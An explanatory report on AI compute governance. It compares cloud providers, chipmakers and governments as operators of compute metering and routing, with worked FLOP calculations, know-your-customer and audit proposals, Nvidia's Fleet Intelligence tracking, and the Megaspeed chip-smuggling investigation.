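# Who should operate the metering and routing of AI compute

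## What compute metering and routing involve

AI compute is the processing capacity used to train AI systems and run them for users. At the frontier, it comes from accelerators, which are chips specialised for the vast numbers of multiplications and additions that AI requires. A single data centre may hold tens of thousands of them. Data centres are expensive, so many AI developers rent capacity from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Others, including Google and Meta, run their own data centres.

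Metering means counting how much capacity each customer or team uses, and routing means deciding which machines take which job. Cloud providers have long done both for billing and engineering. Governments have since begun to write laws and export controls in terms of compute, so the same counts can now determine whether a model falls under a regulation or a shipment of chips needs a licence. This makes it more important who produces them. The candidates are cloud providers, chipmakers, governments, and a body with no stake in the parties it measures.

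### Counting work and directing it

Metering means measuring how much compute a customer, model or site uses. The measurement can be as coarse as how many hours a customer held a group of chips, or as fine as how many instructions each chip executed. Compute accounting uses these measurements to record how much compute each customer or job used and to check that use against the total available. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to estimates of how much compute a customer uses on a particular cluster (a group of linked computers).

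Accounting measures how much compute a customer uses, but not what the customer uses it for. A customer who rents a cluster for a month could use the same amount of compute for one large training run, several small ones, or inference, which means running a finished model for users. Distinguishing between these uses requires a separate step, which Heim and colleagues call workload classification. The total still puts an upper limit on the compute that any single job could have used.

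A declaration can also be false in how it attributes compute. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer with its own data centre who declares 80% of its compute as inference and 20% as training, while the entire facility works on one large training run. The declared total is correct, but the declared training compute is a fifth of the true figure.

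Routing means deciding which data centre, chip or model handles a piece of work, and in what order. The word covers two different practices. One is placement, in which software assigns a job to a site according to free capacity, electricity prices, distance to the user or laws on where data may go. Customers can limit this choice by contract. Under its 2019 cloud terms, Google let customers choose where it stored certain data. If they made no choice, Google could process and store the data anywhere it or its agents had facilities.

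The other practice is model routing. A company that offers several models behind one interface can send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large model, and the user may see only the answer. Unlike placement, which changes where a computation happens, model routing changes the computation itself, which affects the quality of the answer and the amount of compute used.

### The units

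A FLOP is one floating-point operation, typically the multiplication or addition of two numbers. It measures work done, so it is the usual unit for the size of a training run. FLOP per second measures speed. The two units relate as kilometres do to kilometres per hour, but they are often confused because their abbreviations are similar.

Cloud providers bill mostly by the accelerator-hour, which is one chip allocated to a customer for one hour. The unit is easy to count and hard to dispute, but a new chip can do much more work in an hour than an old one, and an idle hour costs the same as a busy one.

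Users of finished models more often meet the token, a word or fragment of a word, which is the common unit of price for access to a model. A token has no fixed cost in compute. For training, the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, gives the approximation

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. It applies to some large "dense" language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. With ten times the parameters, each token would take ten times the work.

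Total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's capacity, is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. TPP doesn't depend on how much a chip is used, so an unplugged H100 has the same TPP as one running in a busy data centre.

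FLOP and TPP also differ in how they treat precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If a chip runs twice as fast when engineers halve the bit length, its TPP stays the same, but the FLOP it performs in an hour double.

### Capacity made available and capacity used

A provider can calculate a customer's compute use from the hardware it allocated or from what the chips did. Heim and colleagues call these the theoretical and empirical compute budgets. The theoretical budget multiplies the peak speed of the rented chips by the rental period and an assumed level of use. Every provider already has the data for this because it needs them for billing. Heim and colleagues recommend the theoretical budget mainly as an upper limit, for identifying the few customers with enough hardware to train a frontier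 model, though it is only a true upper limit if the calculation assumes the chips ran at 100% of peak speed.

The empirical figure is based on measurements. Chips have performance counters that record how many instructions they have executed, though reading the counters may require a tool from the chip's vendor. Providers can also observe data flow to and from a chip's memory, traffic between chips, and each machine's power draw. Power is the least precise of these measures, because consumption rises when a chip is working but not in proportion to the work. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and heard that firms often already collect such data to optimise their services.

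The rule being enforced determines whether to measure the work chips do over a period or the capacity available at a given moment. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, match work done to thresholds for training runs, and available capacity to caps on what a provider may supply. A customer who rents 10,000 chips and leaves them idle has used almost no compute, yet could begin a large training run tomorrow.

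### From readings to a total

The standard formula, which Avellar and Grunewald and the Commission share, is:

**compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips**

Peak speed comes from the chip's specifications, and the time and number of chips come from the provider's logs. Utilisation, the share of theoretical peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, is harder to determine. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

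Take 10,000 H100s that run for 30 days at 40% utilisation. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so the sum is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 × 10,000, or about 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same month looks different in each unit:

| Unit | What it counts | 10,000 H100s over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Work done | About 1.03 × 10²⁵ |
| FLOP per second | Speed | About 9.9 × 10¹⁸ at peak, 4.0 × 10¹⁸ achieved |
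| Accelerator-hours | Chips allocated, times hours | 7.2 million |
| Tokens | Text processed in training | About 17 trillion, for a dense model with 100 billion parameters |
| TPP | Capacity of the hardware | About 158 million |

With everything else unchanged, a utilisation of 34%, which Heim and colleagues assume in one of their calculations, lowers the total to 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A utilisation of 50%, which the European Commission assumes in its worked examples, raises it to 1.28 × 10²⁵. The bill would be the same in both cases, for 7.2 million accelerator-hours. The legal position might differ, because the EU's threshold for its strictest class of models, 10²⁵ FLOP, lies between the two totals. This cluster crosses it at a utilisation of about 39%.

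The Commission allows for some of this uncertainty by letting developers use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the estimate they report. They must also document their assumptions. For a reported 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that margin runs from about 7.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.34 × 10²⁵, which includes both of the alternative answers. An honest estimate for a run near the threshold can therefore fall on either side of it.

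If a provider cannot measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald propose that it multiply billed accelerator-hours by a default value or infer the work from power consumption. Whoever picks the default has real influence on the result. The peak speed also needs care because it depends on precision. If a chip is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and the utilisation figure refers to the 8-bit peak, then using the 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run misses half of the operations.

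A developer can check the hardware estimate against the token formula, since it knows how many parameters its model has and how many tokens went into it. Its cloud provider normally cannot, because providers do not typically inspect or retain customers' code and data, according to Heim and colleagues. An outsider who wants both estimates therefore needs the cooperation of the provider, which has the logs, and the developer, which has the model.

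### What the count is for

Billing is the oldest and least demanding use of metering. The provider needs to know only how much hardware the customer used and for how long, not what the customer did with it.

A legal compute threshold applies to a particular model, so the count has to separate that model's training from everything else on the same machines, and someone has to decide which work belongs to it. For models that might reach the EU threshold, the European Commission includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even for samples that are discarded. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 therefore counts the compute for all 100. Developers need not count safety evaluations, failed experiments with synthetic data whose results they throw away, or recomputation that saves memory. A counter on the chip would register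 that recomputation like any other operations, so even a perfect hardware reading would differ from the legal quantity.

Export controls can limit either computing capacity or its use. The US limit of 12 million TPP on remote access by companies from China and certain other countries applies to capacity, whether at one data centre or across linked ones, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald also propose auditing cumulative use if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, one day caps how many FLOP a foreign provider may sell to non-US customers.

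Counts also help allocate scarce capacity. Managers need them to divide chips among teams within a company. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, argues for a common accounting standard because existing figures are hard to compare. It says comparable figures would show researchers how compute is distributed across a country and help policymakers judge whether some groups need help getting access.

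The most ambitious use of metering is to verify agreements between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into showing that declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules and showing that no undeclared uses exist. Metering is relevant to both. An inspector could check that the declared jobs add up to the total compute that a data centre should have delivered, estimated for instance from power meters. This is much harder than other uses of metering because the count has to be reliable even when a state is determined to falsify it, and Baker and colleagues concede that many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

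### Five roles inside "operating"

To say that a company or an agency "operates" the metering of compute can mean any of five things:

1. It defines the unit, including what counts as use and what value stands in for a missing measurement.
2. It takes the reading.
3. It keeps the record.
4. It checks the record.
5. It acts on the record, by sending a bill, cutting off a customer, notifying an authority or moving a job up or down the queue.

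Different parties can hold these roles. In the audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the cloud provider collects the logs, calculates each customer's FLOP and compares the result with the customer's billed accelerator-hours. It then reports twice a year to BIS or to an accredited auditor. BIS would set the limit and could penalise breaches. Routing draws mainly on the fifth role, since whoever directs the work acts on readings of what is busy or free.

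In an ordinary cloud contract today, the provider holds all five. Under Google's standard cloud terms (2025), for example, Google sets the prices and may change them at any time unless an order or addendum says otherwise. It determines how much a customer has used with its own measurement tools, and it issues the bill. A customer who disagrees must raise the dispute before payment is due. Google then reviews the dispute itself, and if it finds that it made an error, it gives a credit rather than a cash refund. It may suspend the service for late payment. It may also suspend a customer who does not fix a breach of its acceptable-use policy within 24 hours of being asked, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law or the protection of its infrastructure requires it.

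In a 2021 version of Google's terms, Google's measurement of a customer's use "is final". The October 2025 billing clause drops that phrase, but the arrangement is much the same. The provider also supplies the tools customers use to track their consumption, and Heim and colleagues found that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use. A customer can compare the bill with its own logs, complain, or leave.

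The largest buyers may have more leverage. Google's standard terms do not bind customers who signed a separate offline contract, and an AI company that spends billions on compute can negotiate for audit rights that a small firm that accepts the standard terms will not get.

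## The case for cloud providers

Cloud providers already perform all five roles for billing, so extending what they do may be the easiest way to meter compute for public purposes. A provider has to count accelerator-hours to send a bill, and it knows who pays. It can observe how heavily its chips are being used without reading the customer's code or data. It also controls the machines, so it can slow a customer down or cut it off.

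A government has much less control over the use of computing power if it regulates only chip sales than if it also regulates cloud providers. Heim and Egan (2023) compared the two approaches in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to BIS. An export licence covers a chip's first destination, but after the sale the government has little control over who uses the chip or for what. Buyers can also combine chips from many small purchases into one large cluster. A cloud provider, however, supplies computing power for a limited time and can stop at any point, so a government can tighten or relax the rules after a customer has started work.

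The customers regulators care about most are also few and easy to identify. Heim and Egan used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. They calculated that a training run that size would need at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilisation, and cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. They counted fewer than a dozen organisations that trained at such a scale, and noted that customers who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider first. These figures are from 2023, however, and faster chips reduce the number of machines such a run needs, while more developers pass any fixed threshold as training runs grow.

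Governments often regulate through private companies in a position similar to that of cloud providers. Airlines check passengers' identities and turn some away, and banks report suspicious payments. Cloud providers must by law detect and report child sexual abuse material. As Heim and colleagues point out, far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can run a bank, and each typically serves several AI firms, so a regulator would have few to supervise.

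### Know-your-customer checks

The detailed proposals for giving providers this role grew out of a gap in US export controls. From October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed to address this with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks use to establish who their clients are and who owns them. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, had already called for KYC in AI, and Egan and Heim worked out what a scheme might require. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, partly because it would take business from US providers and encourage China to develop its own capacity.

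Under the proposed scheme, the government would set a threshold of compute, initially at about the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Providers would convert each customer's accelerator-hours into operations and track the running total, receiving warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without having passed the checks would lose access.

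The checks resemble those for opening a large business account. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and details of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25% of it. It would compare these details with government registries and ask what the compute was for. It might also investigate any plan to sublet the capacity. It would then monitor for usage that did not match the stated purpose, such as signs of training by a customer who had said it would only run a finished model.

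Cloud providers would report some customers to the government. Grounds for a report could include being on the Entity List (the US list of foreign parties subject to special export licence requirements), having an unclear source of funding, or requesting far more compute than the leading models of the day require.

Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. Between 1972 and 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and compliance was low. A $500,000 penalty for the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reporting. Egan and Heim therefore want regulators to show that they will heavily penalize providers who deliberately ignore their duties. They also warn that providers will understand the technology better than a new regulator, and that the government will need outside experts to avoid regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to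 serve the industry it supervises.

A common objection to KYC is its cost. Financial firms in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Heim and Egan reply that banks have to check every customer, while a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would affect only a few customers, all of whom spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Some also object that providers already vet customers of that size. Heim and Egan answer that some companies do only what the law strictly requires, and that a common scheme would give the government consistent reports.

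The claim that providers know their customers is most accurate for the companies that sign their contracts. If one of those companies resells the capacity, the provider may know little about the firms that buy it. Under a US rule in force since 19 November 2026, operators of data centres abroad may need to learn more about their customers' customers than their existing contracts allow, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

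### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

In 2024 Heim and colleagues built on the KYC scheme and described four capacities in which a provider could support AI regulation.

A developer's model sits on the provider's machines, so the provider has to keep thieves out. It controls the locks, cameras and guards, the firmware on the hardware, and the network's firewalls. The customer is responsible for its own staff and for who can log in to its account. Heim and colleagues judge that a careful provider and a careful customer can together stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group. They therefore suggest that governments set a higher security standard for any provider whose infrastructure can train frontier models, as the United States already does for data centres that handle certain health and defence data. Security has little to do with metering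 itself, but whoever keeps detailed compute records has to protect them too.

**Record keeping.** Heim and colleagues drew on interviews and published privacy policies to establish what providers know about their customers:

| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
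| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but probably with a loss of performance |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, but probably with a loss of performance |
| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No | Providers do not normally see it |

Billing data are the most useful data for metering because customers can hardly alter them. The provider and the customer also have a reason to catch each other's errors, since the provider gains from overcounting hours and the customer from undercounting them.

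The provider would have to keep these records and give the state access to some of them. Heim and colleagues distinguish between keeping a record and reporting it. A regulator could obtain high-level totals on request, while the details would stay with the provider unless an investigation or court case required them. The law could require the provider to report a very large training run without being asked. After an accident, investigators could use the records to find out who had trained and deployed the model.

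Heim and Egan also propose collecting some information about customers below the threshold. Every six months, US providers would tell the Department of Commerce how much compute they had contracted to each region of the world. A sudden rise in one country might mean that developers there were splitting up their work to avoid scrutiny, or renting capacity for small jobs to free their own chips for training.

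**Verification.** The provider compares a customer's declarations with the usage it can observe. Suppose developers must notify the government before they train a model above a certain size. A customer who rents enough chips for such a run says it is training several smaller models. The provider checks whether the usage fits that description and, if it does not, asks for an explanation or refers the case to the regulator. How reliably a provider can tell these uses apart is a separate technical problem. Heim and colleagues would allow spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. To limit the intrusion, they suggest that providers contact the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

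A cloud provider can check a customer's identity and estimate how much compute the customer uses, but it cannot tell which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. To find out, it would have to read the customer's code and data, which Heim and colleagues consider unacceptable. They see more promise in confidential computing, which shields a workload inside the chip and lets the customer reveal only selected facts about it. When they wrote, nobody had fully validated these techniques for this purpose in commercial use.

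**Enforcement.** A provider can refuse to supply more than a set amount of compute until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. It can also slow or stop a workload, or close the customer's account. Heim and colleagues consider action against accounts highly feasible because providers already take it. Action against a particular model is harder because the provider would have to inspect the customer's code or data to identify the model. To stop one dangerous model, a provider might therefore have to shut down the whole account.

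This power needs limits. Heim and colleagues call for formal rules on when developers may use compute at a given scale, official channels between providers and regulators, and an appeals process. They also want to separate enforcement from verification. The police might have grounds to stop a customer whose usage looks normal to the provider, while a violation the provider discovers might warrant a milder response than cutting off access.

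In most of this scheme, the provider carries out rules made by the government, which sets the threshold, defines which customers are high-risk and decides how to respond to a report. Heim and colleagues leave some room for self-regulation. Providers could write safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them on their own authority, much as Google can already suspend customers who break its acceptable-use policy. But they mainly propose that providers act as intermediaries, and they describe their work as a conceptual model rather than a policy ready for adoption.

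### The compute provisioning audit

In August 2026, Avellar and Grunewald turned part of this model into a procedure, the compute provisioning audit. It would establish how much compute a provider had supplied to each customer, so that BIS could enforce a cap on sales to non-US customers if it ever set one. The audit has four steps:

1. **Collect the data.** The provider gathers its allocation logs, which record the chips it assigned to customers, and its billing or usage records. It links them to a unique identifier for each customer and adds readings of utilisation or power draw where it has them.
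2. **Calculate the compute.** For each customer, the provider applies the standard formula for FLOP, with an estimate of utilisation if it has no measurement.
3. **Add up and cross-check.** The provider adds up all of a customer's jobs for the period and checks the result against the total accelerator-hours it billed.
4. **Report.** Twice a year, the provider sends BIS or an accredited auditor the total FLOP for each customer, with billing and utilisation records to support the figures.

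The cross-check would reveal a gap if, for example, a provider billed a customer for 7.2 million H100-hours but the jobs in its logs used only 6.9 million. The other 300,000 hours might be idle time or a job that never entered the logs. At 40% utilisation, that many hours would be enough for about 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The procedure is appealing largely because it demands little of the government. BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, so Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that would not require many more officials. To limit the burden on providers, they suggest applying the audit only to customers who use more than a certain number of accelerator-hours a quarter in high-risk jurisdictions. Based on their judgement rather than a test, they rate the procedure's effectiveness as medium, which means that it provides meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade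 it, for instance by spreading work over several providers.

The word "audit" is a little misleading, because the provider performs all four steps and the outsider receives a report instead of examining the accounts, as in an ordinary audit. The cross-check compares two sets of records from the same company. It can expose careless bookkeeping or a job missing from the logs, but a provider that altered both sets consistently would pass. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods require some trust in the exporter or the owner of the chips. BIS also has no system yet for accrediting the auditors.

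WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as a significant policy shift. However, the rule does not implement this audit, because its threshold applies to available capacity rather than cumulative use.

### Providers that also build models

The main objection to giving providers these roles is that several of the largest also build AI models, or have a financial interest in companies that do. Google trains its own models in its own data centres. Microsoft has close financial ties with OpenAI, as Amazon does with Anthropic. A provider in this position would have to check its own work, or that of a company whose success it profits from. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases, because both sides benefit from rapid progress in AI.

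A provider could understate the compute behind its own model to keep it below a legal threshold, or accept an implausible declaration from a partner. It could also apply the rules more strictly to a partner's rivals, or favour its own models when capacity is scarce. Even a provider with no stake in AI development has a commercial reason to be lenient. Heim and Egan estimated that a customer who trained a model with 10²⁶ operations was worth at least $350 million, and a provider would risk that income by reporting or cutting off the customer.

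One reply is that the law would bind providers whatever their interests, and all of these proposals rely on legal duties to some extent. Egan and Heim would back theirs with penalties. Avellar and Grunewald would make their cap a condition of buying US chips. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers may need an operating licence, like companies that run other critical infrastructure. They would also apply the duties to companies that use their own chips, so that a firm could not escape them by claiming to have no customers. Egan and Heim leave that extension for further research and expect it to need new presidential authority.

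Legal duties have little effect if nobody is likely to discover a breach, so outside checks are important. Heim and colleagues recommend spot checks on providers, with more scrutiny where the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners. If necessary, the regulator could inspect the data centre. They also suggest a registry of chip sales, which would allow a regulator to compare the capacity a provider declares with the chips it has bought. Like Egan and Heim, they propose whistleblower schemes, which could be particularly useful because employees may be the only people who know that a provider's figures are false.

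Avellar and Grunewald give outsiders a smaller part in the provisioning audit, but they separately propose that inspectors visit data centres and check a random sample of serial numbers. These checks would not show how much work the chips had done, but they would help establish how many chips the provider had to account for. Inspectors can also be fooled. In a 2026 US indictment that Avellar and Grunewald discuss, prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already left.

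Another possible safeguard is to separate the staff who measure compute from the staff who build or invest in models. None of these proposals includes such a separation. Heim and colleagues come closest by calling for rules to ensure sufficient independence between providers and their customers. They also suggest using antitrust law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude. Such limits could loosen the ties between Amazon and Anthropic, but they would not separate the provider and developer sides of a company such as Google.

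In-house development also removes the safeguard of ordinary billing, because when a company trains a model on its own machines, there is no independent customer to dispute an invoice. The provisioning audit cross-checks logged jobs against billed hours, and here there may be no billed hours. Heim and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. With such proofs, a regulator could verify a company's compute use without access to its data centre. Until these tools are available, Heim and colleagues expect regulators to rely on financial-style supervision, whistleblowers or direct inspections.

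## The case for chipmakers and meters built into hardware

The main attraction of having the chipmaker supply the meter is that it could measure use that is never billed, such as a company training a model on its own machines. Nvidia sells accelerators to large cloud providers, neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI chips) and developers with their own data centres, so a meter in the chip could measure use by the same definition for all of them.

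A meter built into hardware would take its readings below the provider's own software, so a provider that wanted to understate its use would have to tamper with hardware, which is harder than editing a log. Chipmakers also have leverage. Buyers compete for scarce chips, so a chipmaker can require a meter as a condition of sale without waiting for a law.

The argument is weaker when one company is the chipmaker, provider and developer. Google designs accelerators, installs them in its own data centres and trains its models on them, so if chipmakers operated the meters, Google would be measuring its own use.

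### What Fleet Intelligence reads

Nvidia already offers something close to such a meter. In December 2025 it announced optional software to monitor the "usage, configuration and errors" of graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of accelerator it makes, and in May 2026 it made the software generally available for free as Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads data from the chips and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia, where the customer can view its whole fleet. The agent cannot change any settings, and Nvidia publishes its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

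Nvidia's *Data collection rationale* lists the readings. They cover some parts of a compute record much better than others:

| What a compute record needs | What the agent collects |
|---|---|
| Which chip did the work | Model, serial number and a unique identifier |
| How hard it worked | Utilisation, and the share of time its tensor cores were active |
| How much energy it used | Current power draw, and total energy since the driver was last reloaded |
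| Where it was | The server's public internet address, but no measured location |
| Who used it, and for what job | Nothing |

Fleet Intelligence records use by reading tensor core activity. Tensor cores are the parts of the chip that multiply matrices, which is most of the work in training a large model, so their activity is a good guide to utilisation, the hardest term to establish in the standard formula. A total based on these readings would still be an estimate, because a tensor core can be active without running at full speed. To attribute the work to a customer, someone would have to combine the readings with the provider's logs.

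The tool uses attestation to check a chip's identity and confirm that nobody has altered its firmware. The chip signs measurements of its configuration with a key that Nvidia has certified. A separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand.

Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Hopper chips, the previous generation, can run the agent, but the service does not check their identity this way. They include the H100 and H200, the chips in an alleged $160 million smuggling scheme that Senator Elizabeth Warren cited in a letter to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Nvidia describes signatures only for the integrity check, not for the usage readings. The readings pass through software on the customer's server, where a dishonest operator might be able to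 change them.

### Location from network delay

Nvidia's tracking software can estimate a chip's location from telemetry and network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 5 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

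An operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so the chip can seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Measuring reply times from several known places narrows the area where the chip could be. The reply must come from the chip itself, or a computer left in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shanghai. A secret signing key inside the chip prevents this as long as nobody can extract it.

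It is unclear how Nvidia will apply the method. Its published list of data has no field for network delay, and it has not explained how the location check will work during an audit, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out.

### From optional tool to requirement

Nvidia first required its Fleet Intelligence software in Southeast Asia, where cloud companies had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg. Partners get Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to its chips. The software remained voluntary elsewhere.

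On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes the change as part of a wider compliance programme that includes continued inspections of customers' sites. Nvidia said in a press release, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, that the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". It did not propose using the tool to report how much compute anyone had used.

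Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. By comparison, US chipmakers have approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers alone, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that the company disclosed no penalty for neoclouds that ignore it.

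Even full compliance would not reveal a chip that nobody had enrolled, and a smuggler has no reason to install the agent. The tool is more useful for chips that are enrolled and later disappear. Its inventory shows when each machine last reported, so a machine that stops reporting could prompt an inspection, although it may only have broken down. The records can also contain errors. Nvidia's release notes for *Fleet Intelligence* mention a bug, since fixed, that gave duplicate serial numbers for the GB200, one of the company's newest products.

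A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would direct BIS to require location-tracking mechanisms for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in 2026, and the Senate's annual defence bill included a companion version, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The bill had support from both parties but had not become law by early December, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). As Mondaq describes it, the act concerns where chips are, so it would not by itself create a meter for compute.

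### Usage receipts and limits

A more ambitious approach would keep the count inside hardware that the owner cannot easily alter. In the simplest version, the chip would count its operations, sign the total with its secret key and give the owner a usage receipt that an outsider could verify. In a stricter version, the chip would also stop or slow down after it had used up an allowance, until it received a signed extension.

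*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a more general system in which a "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator and checks its use against a set of rules, while a secure enclosure protects the equipment from tampering. In the design it focuses on, the guarantee processor has direct access to the data moving into and out of the accelerator, so it does not have to rely on what the server reports. The same hardware could start by keeping basic usage records and later check more complicated claims, such as a developer's claim that a run was inference rather than training.

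The paper considers options from firmware changes to custom hardware and suggests that such systems could be developed by 2027. Some components are much closer to use than others. Fleet Intelligence already uses signed proof of identity on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Usage counters exist too, but a trustworthy receipt would need a signed count that the owner could not reset. Nvidia's total-energy reading, for example, resets to zero whenever someone reloads the driver. The enclosure is a harder problem because the owner physically possesses the chip and may have years to attack it. A state could bring far more skill and money to that attack than an ordinary company. Some researchers would therefore put the verification equipment outside the chip.

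Usage limits also raise a security objection. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It said such features would give hackers a way in. The concern is reasonable, since anyone who stole the key that authorises extensions might be able to stop whole data centres or remove their limits. It applies much less to receipts, because a stolen receipt key could let someone forge a usage record but not switch anything off.

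### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is a test of how well a chipmaker can keep track of its chips after selling them. It joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme in 2023, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. The nonprofit research group C4ADS linked the company to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases.

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected a site with Singaporean officials in June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. US investigators are examining allegations that Megaspeed routed large quantities of advanced chips to Chinese firms, while Singapore is investigating alleged false declarations about server purchases. Megaspeed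 denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, initially defended the company's record, saying in November 2026, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one." He was more cautious at a Senate hearing on 3 December, where, according to The Korea Times, he said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was investigating the possibility. He also said that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on the no-sale list after the company could not carry out some inspections of shipments. He acknowledged that Nvidia chips had reached China, and said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

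Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports that in late November, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were units it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia. Chips can leave a site after an inspection, so the discovery does not prove that Nvidia's count was false when Nvidia made it. It also does not establish who moved the servers. In CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*, Dan Traficonte, an expert on US-China technology competition, said that Nvidia's tracking could be consistent with diversion if Megaspeed had sophisticated ways to evade it.

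Regular reports from the chips could have exposed a disappearance sooner than occasional visits. They would have been less helpful if the chips had stayed in Malaysia and Chinese companies had rented them remotely, because the chips would have passed every identity and location check. Such rentals are common. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to S&P Global figures cited by The Korea Times. Nvidia or a regulator would need the cloud provider's customer records to find out who was using the chips.

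### A seller that answers to one government

Nvidia earns money from the sales it is supposed to police. GZERO Media reports that local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro often have to inspect customers' sites, although they have an incentive to sell. The ties can also be personal. Huang told senators that he had not informed Nvidia's board or the government of his relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

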